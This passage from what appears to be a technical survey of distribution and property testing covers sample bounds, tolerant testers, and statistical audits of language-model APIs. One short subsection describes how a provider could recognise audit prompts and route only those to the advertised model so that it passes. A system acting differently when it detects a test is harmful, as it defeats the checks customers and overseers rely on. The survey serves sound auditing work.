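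Sometimes the tester can choose N. Kipnis applies the test to forecasts that assign probabilities to a range of possible values. For each forecast, he takes the probability it gave to values no higher than the one that occurred. If the forecasts are right, these numbers are uniform between 0 and 1, so he can sort them into N equal bins and test for uniformity. If the bins are too wide, errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, but using too many bins leaves too few forecasts in each. With 5,000 forecasts whose errors put these numbers 6.4% from uniform, his formula allows at most 303 bins if the two error probabilities may add up to 10%.

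### Why √N draws are necessary

In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. With N equally likely outcomes, repeats start to appear after about √N draws, and a tester with far fewer draws has no evidence to judge by.

The proof uses a source that picks a secret random half of the codes and then draws uniformly from that half. Its distance from uniform is 50%. As long as no code repeats, m draws from it are m different random codes, exactly as from a fair generator. The probability of any repeat is at most m²/N, much like the limit on finding a cycle in the lower bound for bipartiteness, so with a million codes the tester again needs at least about 580 draws.

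The factor 1/ε² comes from distributions in which the codes are grouped into pairs and a secret coin toss decides which code in each pair is slightly more likely. The two codes have probabilities (1 + 2ε)/N and (1 − 2ε)/N. A single draw from a pair gives no information, since either code could be the more likely one. Two draws from the same pair show the same code with probability 1/2 + 2ε² instead of 1/2. Each such comparison is like tossing a slightly biased coin, and the tester needs order 1/ε⁴ tosses to detect a bias of 2ε². When m is smaller than N, m draws supply only about m²/N tosses, so m must be of order √N/ε². Paninski proved this bound in 2008.

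### Comparing a source with a known reference

Most reference distributions are not uniform. In identity testing, the tester knows the reference exactly and must decide whether the source matches it or is ε-far from it.

A trick turns this into a uniformity test. Suppose a survey should produce the answers "yes", "no" and "unsure" with probabilities 50%, 30% and 20%. The tester assigns five numbered tickets to "yes", three to "no" and two to "unsure", then replaces each answer the survey produces with one of that answer's tickets, picked at random. If the survey matches the reference, all ten tickets are equally likely. If it doesn't, the tickets are exactly as far from uniform as the answers are from the reference. Less convenient reference probabilities require some rounding, but the number of tickets can stay within a constant multiple of N.

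Identity testing therefore also takes order √N/ε² draws. Canonne, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Equivalence Testing*, give the cost including the allowed error δ as

(√(N·log(1/δ)) + log(1/δ))/ε².

For large N, the logarithm is under the square root, so increasing confidence takes fewer draws than repeating the test would. Cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% takes about 1.5 times as many draws, compared with about 2.3 times for repetition.

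### Comparing two unknown sources

Closeness testing checks whether two unknown sources are the same. It can take many more draws than testing against a known source, because items that are common in both sources can hide differences among the rare ones.

Suppose two sources each put half of their probability on the same h heavy items and spread the other half over roughly N light items, with no light item in common, so the sources are 50% apart. Only the light items distinguish them, because light items collide within a source but never between the two. Leaving out constants, m draws from each source produce about m²/N light collisions and m²/h heavy collisions, and the heavy count varies by chance by about m/√h. The light collisions stand out from this noise only if m is at least N/√h.

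A tester with a known reference could ignore the heavy items, but without one it has to find out which items are heavy, and that takes about h draws. Heavy items are easy to recognise when h is small and create little noise when h is large. The worst case is in between, where h equals N/√h and both requirements come to N^(2/3) draws. If the sources differ only on light items that hold a share ε of the probability, the number of useful collisions falls by a factor of ε², and the same balance gives N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) draws.

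The tester of Batu and colleagues splits the items in this way. It estimates the probabilities of heavy items directly and compares the light ones by collisions. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, found a simpler test that needs fewer draws. If an item appears X times among the draws from one source and Y times among the draws from the other, it contributes

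((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y)

to a total. If the sources are the same, each of the X + Y appearances is equally likely to have come from either source, and the contribution averages zero. An item seen once contributes exactly zero. An item seen twice contributes +1 if both draws came from the same source and −1 if they came from different ones. Dividing by X + Y prevents heavy items from drowning out the rest. The tester declares the sources different if the total exceeds a constant times √m.

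This test needs order N^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) or √N/ε² draws, whichever is larger, and no test can do better by more than a constant factor. For a million items, the second expression takes over when ε falls below about 3%. Without constant factors, the costs for N = 1,000,000 are:

| Task | ε = 25% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformity or identity | 16,000 | 10 million |
| Closeness | 63,000 | 10 million |
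| Learning the distribution | 16 million | 10 billion |

The first two rows apply when a source either matches exactly or is ε-far. If the tester must also accept sources that are close but not identical, it needs almost as many draws as there are items.

Two auditors may also reach opposite verdicts on a source that lies between these cases. *Replicable Distribution Testing* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies how many draws it takes to make this unlikely. The auditors agree on a randomly chosen threshold in advance, then take enough draws that their two counts will probably fall on the same side of it. To keep the chance of disagreement below ρ, uniformity testing on a large domain takes about 1/ρ times as many draws, up to logarithmic factors, which is about twenty times as many for ρ = 5%.

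### Asking for less, or assuming more

These bounds are optimal, so a tester can use fewer samples only if the problem changes. One option is a weaker measure of difference. Canonne and colleagues test only whether two sources are identical or have clearly different entropies, where entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. For a fixed N and a small enough ε, this takes fewer samples than testing closeness.

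Assumptions about structure can reduce the number of draws needed far more. Suppose each draw consists of answers to 100 yes-or-no questions. There are N = 2^100 possible draws, so even √N is about 10^15. If each answer depends directly on at most two earlier ones, the distribution is a type of Bayesian network. The test that Canonne and colleagues propose for such networks would need about 2.6 million draws at ε = 25%, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

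*Uniformity Testing for the Monomer-Dimer Model* (2026) does something similar for random pairings in a network. Each draw is a set of edges, no two of which share an end, and every edge has its own weight. The number of possible pairings can grow exponentially with the number of edges, but the number of draws needed to test whether all pairings are equally likely grows only with the square root of the number of edges. These guarantees no longer hold if the assumed structure is wrong.

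### Choosing where to draw

With stronger access to the source, the number of draws a tester needs can be independent of N. In conditional sampling, for example, the tester chooses a set of items and gets a draw from the source restricted to that set.

Suppose the bank's auditor could name two codes and have the generator draw only from those two. She takes one code from the generator and picks another uniformly at random, then draws from the pair 40 times. A fair generator returns each code about half the time. If half of the codes are three times as likely as the rest, there is a 37.5% chance that her first code is one of the likelier ones and her second is not. The first code then comes up in about 30 of the 40 draws. Ten such pairs, or 400 conditional draws, are enough to detect this bias about 95% of the time, regardless of how long the codes are.

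The same idea works for any ε-far source, because at least a fraction ε/2 of the items are noticeably too rare, and the items that are noticeably too common together have at least ε/2 of the probability. Testing order 1/ε² pairs, with order 1/ε² draws for each, is therefore enough up to logarithmic factors.

For strings, a natural form of this access is prefix sampling, in which the tester fixes the beginning of a string and the source completes it. A language model works this way when it continues a given text. The tester can estimate the probability of a whole string by estimating the probability of each symbol given the ones before it and multiplying the results.

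Errors build up over n symbols. Adar (2025), in *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples*, tracks them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of difference that adds up exactly from one symbol to the next. For strings of n bits, this reduces the number of draws per string from order n³/ε² to n²/ε², which he proves is the best possible. At n = 100 and ε = 10%, that is a million draws per string, before constant factors. Ordinary sampling would need about 10^17 draws just to test for uniformity.

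### Seeing the probabilities

Some sources reveal the probability of each item they produce. If the tester can look up the probabilities P(x) and Q(x) that two sources give to any item x, it can use the fact that their total variation distance equals the average of

max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

over draws x from the first source. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality applies, as it did to the clerk's error rate. About 18,400 draws give the distance to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, for any N. This also measures how far apart the sources are, which the collision test can't do. Adar notes that order 1/ε² draws are still enough if the probabilities are only approximately right. Here the tester has to trust whoever supplies the probabilities, or require proof that they are correct.

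### Why text breaks the basic setting

Suppose a language model writes texts of 100 tokens (words or word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible texts, N, is about 10^470, so √N is about 10^235. The bounds above therefore require more samples than anyone could ever collect.

The birthday argument shows how little a large sample can reveal in this case. One source might pick uniformly from all these texts, and another from a secret random list of 10^20 of them. Their distance is almost 100%. But a million draws from the list have only about a one in 200 million chance of containing a repeat, and without a repeat the sample can't help a tester tell the two sources apart. Real text is much less varied than this, but a tester can use that only if it knows something about how the text is distributed.

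In *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages*, Agarwal, Singh and Thakkar (2025) assume that the reference distribution is described by a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from state to state and writes a symbol at each step. A string's probability is the sum, over all paths that write it, of the product of the weights along each path. Very long strings are exponentially rare in such a distribution, so the tester picks a length θ that the reference exceeds with probability below ε/3, discards longer samples, and runs an identity test on the rest.

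That leaves about k = |Σ|^(θ+1) possible strings, where |Σ| is the number of symbols. The test uses on the order of √k/ε² + k/log k samples, up to logarithmic factors. The second term arises because the identity test has to tolerate small differences. With the four letters of DNA and θ = 10, k is about 4 million and the second term is about 275,000. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and θ = 3, k is about 6 × 10^18.

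In October 2026, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues tried to connect this test to language models in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compute each output from weighted averages over all earlier tokens. Agarwal and colleagues show that a network reading one token at a time can compute such an average from running totals, and they then approximate that network with a weighted automaton. Building the automaton requires a table with a row and a column for every string of up to θ tokens. With θ = 3 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table would have about 10^28 entries. They have not run the method on a real model.

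Their theorem is also too strong, because it has the tester accept every source whose distance from the reference is below ε and reject every source whose distance is above ε. No fixed number of samples is enough for this, since a source just below ε and one just above it can be almost identical. A correct version needs a gap between the distances at which the tester must accept and those at which it must reject.

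### Paying to check single draws

So far, every draw came from the source under test, but in practice the relevant data may be a small part of a much larger pool. Someone studying incomes in a small minority may have only a sample of the whole population, and finding out who belongs to the minority takes time and intrudes on people's privacy.

Black and Ye (2025), in *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries*, study the case where a share λ of the draws comes from the distribution of interest and the rest can come from any other distribution. Draws are easy to get, but the tester must use a verification query to learn whether a particular draw is relevant, and it tries to use few of them. It needs some queries because the irrelevant draws may exactly cancel the unevenness of the relevant ones and make the whole pool look uniform.

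The obvious method is to check every draw until enough relevant ones appear. For uniformity, this takes order √N/(ε²λ) draws and as many checks. Black and Ye show that extra draws can replace checks. With m draws, where m is between order √N/(ε²λ) and order N, the tester needs only order N/(m·ε⁴·λ²) checks. It needs fewer because it looks at the draws before deciding which ones to check.

For N = 1,000,000, ε = 25% and λ = 10%, leaving out constants and logarithms, the options are:

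| Draws | Checks |
|---|---|
| 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 1 million | 25,600 |
| 160 million | 160 |

The last row uses a different method, which also works for closeness. Black and Ye prove that the trade-off for uniformity is the best possible as long as m is at most N/100. They find a similar trade-off for closeness, where the number of checks falls with the square of m. Extra draws don't help when there are only two possible items. For example, estimating a coin's probability of heads to within ε takes on the order of 1/(ε²λ) checks, however many unchecked tosses the tester has.

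## Auditing deployed models and training data by sampling

Many companies sell access to language models through an API, which takes a prompt from a customer's program and returns text. The customer can't see which model produced the text. A provider can save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or a quantised version of the right one, with its numbers stored less precisely. An auditor can compare the API's answers with those of a trusted copy of the advertised model. This is closeness testing, but the domain is far too large for the general bounds to be useful.

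### Partial matches instead of collisions

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) made this comparison practical in *Model Equality Testing*. Their null hypothesis, the assumption that the test can reject, is that the API's completions of a given set of prompts have the same distribution as the reference model's. They used 25 short passages from Wikipedia as prompts and had the models continue each for up to 50 tokens. A test that relies on exact repeats may never find one among texts this long.

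Gao and colleagues count partial matches instead. They define the similarity of two completions of the same prompt as the number of positions at which both have the same token. A similarity function of this type is called a kernel, and this one is a Hamming kernel. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is then

(average similarity of two API completions) + (average similarity of two reference completions) − 2 · (average similarity of one of each).

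The MMD is zero if the two distributions are the same. If only identical completions counted as similar, the MMD would be the sum of (P(y) − Q(y))² over all completions y, and the test would amount to counting collisions. The Hamming kernel instead computes this sum of squares for the token at each position and adds the results. A small sample is enough to compare token frequencies, but the test no longer detects differences in how tokens combine. For example, if one source writes "yes yes" or "no no" with equal probability, and another writes "yes no" or "no yes" with equal probability, their MMD under this kernel is zero even though they never produce the same text.

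To find out how large an MMD could arise by chance, the auditor can randomly split all the completions into two new groups and recompute the MMD, many times over. She flags a difference if the original MMD is among the largest 5%. When both sources are the same, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for every possible distribution. The test has no similar worst-case limit on how often it misses a substitution. Its power, the chance of flagging a source that really differs, has to be measured for particular substitutes. This is also true of the other audits below.

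The test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of five models, using an average of 10 completions per prompt, or 250 from each source. It needed fewer samples than the closeness statistic of Chan and colleagues, to which completions that appear only once contribute nothing.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints, each of which served one provider's version of one of four Llama models. The test flagged 11 endpoints and cost less than $1 per audit. If all 31 had matched the reference, the test's 5% false-alarm rate would have led to only one or two flags on average. A flag shows only that the endpoint's output distribution differs from the reference's, and the cause could be a cheaper model, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling code.

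### Mixed traffic and honest differences

A provider can also send only some of its requests to a substitute, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* If the advertised model has distribution P and a substitute with distribution R answers a share ρ of requests, customers see the mixture (1 − ρ)P + ρR. The mixture's total variation distance from P is ρ times R's. The MMD is made of squared differences, so it is multiplied by ρ². At ρ = 20%, it is 4% of its value under full substitution. Random error in the estimate is inversely proportional to the sample size, so the test needs about 25 times as many completions for the same power, or 6,250 instead of 250.

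Cai and colleagues tried this with large Llama models and their 8-bit quantised versions. When the quantised version supplied 20% of the completions, the test's power fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, power was usually close to 5% even when the quantised version supplied all the completions.

With enough samples, the test will also reject honest providers, because its null hypothesis is exact equality and honest endpoints don't match the reference exactly. Different software and hardware round numbers differently, which can change the choice of a token and everything after it. Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and compared their own copies of two models with API services on 100 prompts, and the outputs never matched exactly.

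Distance from the reference distribution alone can't distinguish an honest provider from one that sometimes substitutes another model. An honest provider whose software shifts its output distribution by 3% is as far from the reference as a provider that answers 10% of requests with a model 30% away and the rest with the reference model.

### Looking for single suspicious answers

The two providers' answers may still deviate in different ways. Changing the settings tends to shift all the answers a little, while a substitute model may write a few answers that the advertised model would almost never write.

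Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, based a test on this difference. Their broader null hypothesis is that the advertised model wrote all the answers, under some legitimate combination of settings. The auditor needs the model's weights to compute the probability of each token in an answer. The negative logarithm of that probability is the token's surprisal. For each answer, she adds up the surprisals, subtracts the total expected if the model had written it, and divides by the standard deviation. A score above 3 marks the answer as atypical.

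Providers often don't disclose their temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The auditor therefore first finds the temperature at which the batch's scores average about zero, then counts the atypical answers. To set the threshold for that count, she runs the model herself under 16 to 19 combinations of settings. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test flags an endpoint if more than 7 of 200 answers are atypical. If a substitute writes 10% of the answers, about 20, roughly 8 of those have to be atypical for the test to flag the endpoint.

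On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. The power against 10% substitution, with 200 requests, depended on the substitute:

| Substitute for Qwen3.8-27B | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (another family) | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (smaller sibling) | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (sibling with a different design) | 73% | 100% |
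| Qwen3.6-27B (previous release), from a third party | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

Mei and colleagues gave two older tests the same range of legitimate settings and found that neither had any power against their main substitutes at 10%. One was the MMD test. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), ranks each API answer among a local copy's answers to the same prompt. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so the auditor can test the ranks for uniformity.

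An auditor still learns nothing from a pass about the substitute in the last row of the table. On longer answers, the test's power to detect that substitute never exceeded 7%, even with 25% substitution and 400 requests. The limit on false alarms also holds only for the settings the auditor included. When Mei and colleagues left out settings that discourage repetition, the test flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits.

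### Tests that need only text

Nobody outside the developer has the weights of a closed model, but the audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) needs only text from the API and from an endpoint that the auditor trusts. The auditor asks for random numbers or short random strings, because models produce them in recognisable patterns. A classifier trained on answers from known models identifies "tells", answers that would be unusual for the advertised model.

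Suppose a substitute model answers a share ε of the requests and produces a tell with probability q. Then the probability that m answers contain no tell is at most (1 − εq)^m, the same formula as the clerk's. With ε = 10% and q = 50%, 59 answers give a 95% chance of at least one tell. But a single tell is good evidence only if the advertised model hardly ever produces one. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 59 answers, the advertised model must produce the tell in fewer than about one in 1,200 answers. If no tell is that rare in the advertised model, the auditor has to detect a small change in a rate, and the number of queries can again grow as 1/ε².

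Zhang and colleagues tested 272 pairs of an advertised model and a substitute, and found 218 of them distinct enough to audit. When the substitute answered 30% of requests, the test used 80 queries and detected the substitution 85% of the time on average across those 218 pairs, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. It also distinguished 14 of 15 pairs of providers serving the same open-weight model, which the researchers attribute to quantisation and low-level software. As with the MMD test, a flag therefore doesn't prove that a different model answered.

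*One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by how often they give each one-token answer. An API's count of the tokens in a prompt is less useful. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (Chen, 2026), a study of 4,320 API calls, found that matching counts indicate a shared way of splitting text into tokens, but that a mismatch alone doesn't rule out that two models belong to the same family.

A customer may only need to know whether an endpoint has changed since they first measured it. In 2025, software faults at Anthropic degraded some Claude models' answers for weeks before anyone noticed, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at the peak. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues give this example in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). To detect such changes, they look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely first token of the response.

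At low temperature, such ties are extremely sensitive to small changes in the model. A model gives each token a score, and at temperature T the odds between two tokens are e^(g/T), where g is the gap between their scores. If an update opens a gap of 0.01 between two tied tokens, their probabilities at T = 1 become 50.25% and 49.75%, and detecting the change would take hundreds of thousands of samples. At T = 0.001, the odds become about 22,000 to 1, and a few samples are enough.

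Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints. Finding the ties took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of them. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods of similar accuracy. It tests only whether an endpoint has changed since the first measurement, so an endpoint that served the wrong model from the start will pass.

### A provider who recognises the audit

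The guarantees of property testing depend on the object being fixed before the tester chooses its queries, but a provider can see each prompt before choosing which model will answer it. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise standard test questions and send only those to the advertised model. A provider that did this perfectly would pass any test based on its answers. The rank test uses ordinary prompts, which are harder to recognise as tests, but it has not been tried against a provider who knows how it works.

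Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can certify what software and model they are running. Using one reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. This approach requires the provider to cooperate and the customer to trust the hardware manufacturer.

### Was a collection used in training?

A publisher might want to know whether a developer trained a model on the publisher's papers. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on, but the effect can be too weak to show whether a single document was in the training data. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) therefore combines evidence from 30 to 100 documents.

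The auditor needs the model's token probabilities for any text she submits. To fit a scoring rule, she needs some documents that she knows were or were not used in training. She also needs a separate comparison set that she knows the developer did not use. If the developer may have used the collection for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data), she needs access to the original model too. The null hypothesis is that scores in the collection and the comparison set have the same distribution. The test compares score differences between the two groups with those within each, much like the MMD, and sets the threshold by shuffling documents between the groups.

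Niu and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B using collections of scientific papers in which half the papers came from the model's training data. The test rejected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. Identifying which papers were used in training was much harder. When at most 10% of identifications could be wrong on average, the method found fewer than a tenth of those papers. It found about three quarters of the medical questions and answers used for fine-tuning.

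A collection can pass the test even if a small share of its documents was used for training. In an experiment with synthetic texts, the test rejected only 9% to 26% of collections when a tenth of their documents had been used for fine-tuning.

The 5% limit on false alarms is a theorem, but it assumes that the comparison documents are interchangeable with unused documents in the collection. If the joint distribution of scores is within total variation distance δ of one that meets this condition, the false alarm rate is at most 5% + δ. A publisher who compares old books with new ones could therefore get a false alarm just because the writing differs. In the medical experiment, a comparison set with too many long answers pushed the share of wrong accusations above the 10% limit in collections where only a tenth of the records had been used.

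### Does a change in the prompt matter?

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a test of whether an intervention, such as adding "Act as a doctor" to a medical question, changes a model's answers. The null hypothesis is that the answers have the same distribution with and without the intervention. The auditor needs only text from the model. She samples k answers with the intervention and k without it, then measures how similar they are using an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. She compares the similarities between the two groups with those within the group without the intervention, and shuffles the answers to set the threshold for rejecting the null hypothesis. The paper leaves the choice of k to the auditor.

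With GPT-4, the test found a significant change for "comedian" and for a reviewer at a machine-learning conference, but not for "child", "robot from the future" or any of four medical roles. Shuffling limits false alarms here too, as long as the answers are independent. A pass means only that the test, using the chosen embedding, detected no significant shift in meaning in k answers.

The choice of embedding model can change whether a test passes or fails. In one experiment, all four medical roles passed with the first embedding model and failed with each of three others. With those three, the shifts were small, from 0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for "child". The size of the shift is more useful than the pass-or-fail result to an auditor who wants to know whether a change matters in practice.

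### Measuring unfairness with chosen queries

Fairness audits usually estimate a quantity rather than test a hypothesis. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, study models that score texts, for example by toxicity. Their unfairness measure is the difference between two groups of people in the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The auditor needs the model's scores and a pool of texts, about 50,000 in their experiments, with known correct labels and group memberships.

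The method chooses which of these texts to submit. It trains two small language models to reproduce the scores seen so far, one while making the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other while making it as small as possible. It then submits the texts on which the two models disagree most, and repeats until their gaps are close.

On a classifier with a large built-in bias, the method needed 144 queries to reduce the average error to 0.02, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On GPT-4.1-mini, which had to infer people's occupations from short biographies, the method needed 340 queries and random sampling needed 1,748. The difference was smaller for a target error of 0.05, which took 148 queries with the method and 212 with random sampling on GPT-4.1-mini.

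These savings were measured and have no worst-case guarantee. The interval between the two gaps is reliable only if the small models imitate the audited one well enough. It contained the true gap in over 95% of checks on the first classifier, but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Hartmann and colleagues advise treating it as a rough guide when the models differ this much. An error of 0.02 is large for GPT-4.1-mini, whose true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an audit that meets the target could still report almost no gap where there is one.

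## Accepting objects that are almost right

If the largest number in a sorted list of the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000 is moved to position 500,000, the list runs from 1 to 499,999, jumps to 1,000,000, then continues from 500,000 to 999,999. Changing that one entry would put the list in order. But the binary-search test compares every entry it picks with the middle one, so it finds a fault whenever it picks from the second half. Half of all rounds fail, and a test with 299 rounds is practically certain to reject the list. *Let's Try to Be More Tolerant* (Ron, 2025) gives this example.

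The test's guarantee covers only perfect lists and ε-far ones, so rejecting a list with a few flaws doesn't violate it. But real data nearly always has a few flaws, and a test that rejects all of it is useless.

### Two thresholds

Parnas, Ron and Rubinfeld (2004), in *Tolerant Property Testing and Distance Approximation*, defined a tolerant tester, which has two thresholds, ε₁ < ε₂. It accepts any object within distance ε₁ of the property with probability at least 2/3, and rejects any object that is ε₂-far from the property with probability at least 2/3. It may give either answer for objects in between. When ε₁ = 0, the definition reduces to that of an ordinary tester.

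Goldreich (2016) notes in *Ramifications and related topics* that one-sided error is of no use here. If a tester has read at most a fraction ε₁ of the object, a perfect object changed only in those places could have given the same answers, so the tester can never be sure that it should reject. For an object with a million entries and ε₁ = 1%, the tester would have to read more than 10,000 of them.

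Suppose a company buys a million labelled photographs. It knows that about 1% of the labels are wrong and accepts that, but it wants to return the dataset if 5% or more are wrong. An expert can check any label.

Checking 59 random labels and rejecting at the first mistake would catch a 5% error rate with 95% probability. It would also reject a dataset with 1% wrong labels 45% of the time, and checking more labels would make that rejection more likely. The expert should count mistakes instead. Among 181 random labels, she expects about two mistakes if 1% are wrong and nine if 5% are wrong. If she accepts up to four, she rejects the 1% dataset 3.6% of the time and accepts the 5% dataset 4.9% of the time. Tolerating a few mistakes triples the number of labels she must check, but that number still doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

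### Tolerant testing and estimating the distance

A tolerant tester that works for every pair of thresholds is nearly equivalent to a procedure that estimates the distance. Ron explains how to build each from the other. To build a tolerant tester from an estimator, one runs the estimator with an accuracy of half the gap between ε₁ and ε₂ and accepts if the estimate is below the midpoint.

A tolerant tester can be used to search for the distance. The first round uses thresholds 1/3 and 2/3. If the tester accepts, the distance is below 2/3, and if it rejects, the distance is above 1/3. If the distance is between the thresholds, both conclusions are true, so either answer is fine. Each round removes a third of the remaining range, so ten rounds give the distance to within one percentage point. Each round has to take the majority of several runs, because the chance of an error adds up over the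 rounds.

This equivalence ignores constant factors, which can be large. Half the company's gap is two percentage points, and Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size of about 4,600 labels for estimating an error rate that accurately. The expert needed only 181 because both of her error rates are close to zero.

### Linearity: a rejection rate that follows the distance

The BLR test for linear functions is easy to make tolerant. Bellare and colleagues showed that a function at distance D from linear fails with probability exactly 3D − 6D² plus four times the chance that all three queried values are wrong. That chance is at most D², because x and y are independent and the values at both must be wrong. The failure rate is therefore between 3D − 6D² and 3D − 2D².

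With the company's thresholds, a function within 1% of linear fails at most 2.98% of BLR tests, and a function at least 5% away fails at least 13.5%. Running 66 tests and rejecting if five or more fail keeps both error probabilities below 5%. This takes 198 queries. The ordinary test at ε = 5% takes 63 queries (21 runs), so tolerance again requires about three times as many.

Many other testers already have a little tolerance. Suppose each of a tester's q queries, taken by itself, is uniformly random, and the object differs from a perfect one in at most a fraction 1/(10q) of its places. The tester then queries a changed place with probability at most 1/10, and otherwise behaves as it would on the perfect object. Goldreich points out that repeating the test makes up for the lost 10%. The tolerance gained this way shrinks as the number of queries grows, and is about 0.03% at 303 queries. The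 binary-search test gets none, because it queries the middle entry in every round.

### Lists and monotone rules

Parnas and colleagues estimated a list's distance from sorted by counting pairs of entries that are out of order. No entry is used in more than one pair, and pairs are collected until no more can be added. If there are M pairs, at least M entries have to change, at least one from each pair. Changing all 2M paired entries is enough, since the remaining entries are in order among themselves. So M gives the distance to within a factor of two.

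The algorithm estimates M by sampling. It starts from the list's median value. Every entry above the median in the first half of the list can be paired with an entry at or below it in the second half. The remaining out-of-order pairs each lie within one half, where the same idea applies.

The number of queries grows as the seventh power of log n. For a million entries that is over a billion before constants, so reading the whole list would take fewer queries. Ron reports that Ailon, Chazelle and others reduced the number to about log n divided by the distance, or roughly 2,000 queries at a distance of 1%, ignoring constants and smaller logarithms. Saks and Seshadhri later showed how to bring the factor of two as close to one as desired by using more queries.

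Tolerant testing takes many more queries than ordinary testing for monotone rules with n yes-or-no inputs. An ordinary tester needs about √n queries, but a tolerant one that fixes its queries in advance needs a number exponential in about n^(1/4), according to a lower bound by Chen, De and others that Ron describes.

### Graphs

In the dense model, Fischer and Newman proved that for every testable property, a graph's distance from the property can also be estimated with a sample whose size doesn't depend on the graph. If a tester reads all pairs among q random vertices, its chance of accepting depends only on how often each small pattern occurs in the graph. Those frequencies can be calculated approximately from a regular division of the vertices and the density of edges between its groups. An estimator can therefore work out such a summary of the graph and calculate how far it is from one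 that the tester would accept.

The original proof made the sample size a tower of exponentials whose height grows with q. According to Gishboliner and Shapira, a weaker kind of regularity reduces this to a double exponential in q. If the ordinary test samples 20 vertices, this bound still has about 200 million digits, leaving out constants. A single exponential is enough for hereditary properties. Nobody knows whether estimation must need many more queries than testing in general, but for some properties it doesn't. For example, estimating a graph's distance from being k-colourable takes a number of queries polynomial in the inverse of the accuracy.

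Sampling random vertices is enough to estimate how many edges must be added to connect a sparse graph. Each vertex gets the weight 1/s, where s is the number of vertices in its connected piece. The weights in each piece add up to 1, so the total weight is the number of pieces, and connecting the graph takes one edge fewer than that. The estimator averages the weights of random vertices, exploring outwards from each to find s. If it finds more than r vertices, it can stop and count the weight as zero, which leaves out fewer than n/r pieces in a graph on n vertices.

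Tolerance makes some properties much harder to test. Fischer and Fortnow (2004), in *Tolerant Versus Intolerant Testing for Boolean Properties*, constructed properties of strings that an ordinary tester can check with a constant number of queries but a tolerant tester cannot. One of their constructions attaches a certificate to data that is otherwise hard to check. The certificate takes up so little of the string that destroying it leaves the string close to correct. A tolerant tester must accept that string too, so it can't rely on the certificate. Later work by Ben-Eliezer, Fischer and others widened the gap with properties for which a tolerant tester must read almost the whole string.

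### Why distributions need almost N draws

The collision test for uniformity fails when it must also accept slightly uneven sources, because a single overused login code can add thousands of collisions. An auditor could check for such a code, but other cases are harder.

Two generators, A and B, each draw from N codes. In A, half of the codes have probability 1.5/N and the other half 0.5/N, so its distance from uniform is 25%. In B, an eighth of the codes have probability 2/N, an eighth never appear, and the rest have probability 1/N, so its distance is 12.5%. Two draws match with probability 1.25/N in both generators. Three draws are also equally likely to match in both, because the deviations above and below 1/N are symmetric. The generators first differ in how often four draws match, and such matches are rare until the auditor has about N^(3/4) draws.

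More elaborate pairs of sources agree on many more of these counts, up to about log N of them. Telling them apart takes order N/log N draws, as Valiant and Valiant proved for the case where ε₁ is a constant fraction of ε₂. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, worked out the cases in between. Their tester uses on the order of

√N/ε₂² + N · max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂²,

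draws, and no tester can improve on the second term by more than a factor of about log N. For a million codes and ε₂ = 25%, leaving out constants, the formula gives:

| Tolerated distance (ε₁) | Draws |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16,000 |
| 0.1% | 32,000 |
| 1% | 176,000 |
| 5% | 816,000 |
| 12.5% | 4 million |

A tolerance of 0.1% therefore requires almost no extra draws, but 1% requires about eleven times as many draws as zero tolerance. The auditor doesn't have to choose ε₁ in advance, because the tester never uses it. The number of draws determines how much the tester tolerates.

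An auditor who can already take order N draws needs only slightly more to be much more confident in the result. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a tolerant tester that uses order (N + log(1/δ))/(ε₂ − ε₁)² draws, where δ is the chance of error. With a million codes, cutting δ from 5% to 0.1% adds about 4 to the million in the numerator.

### Juntas

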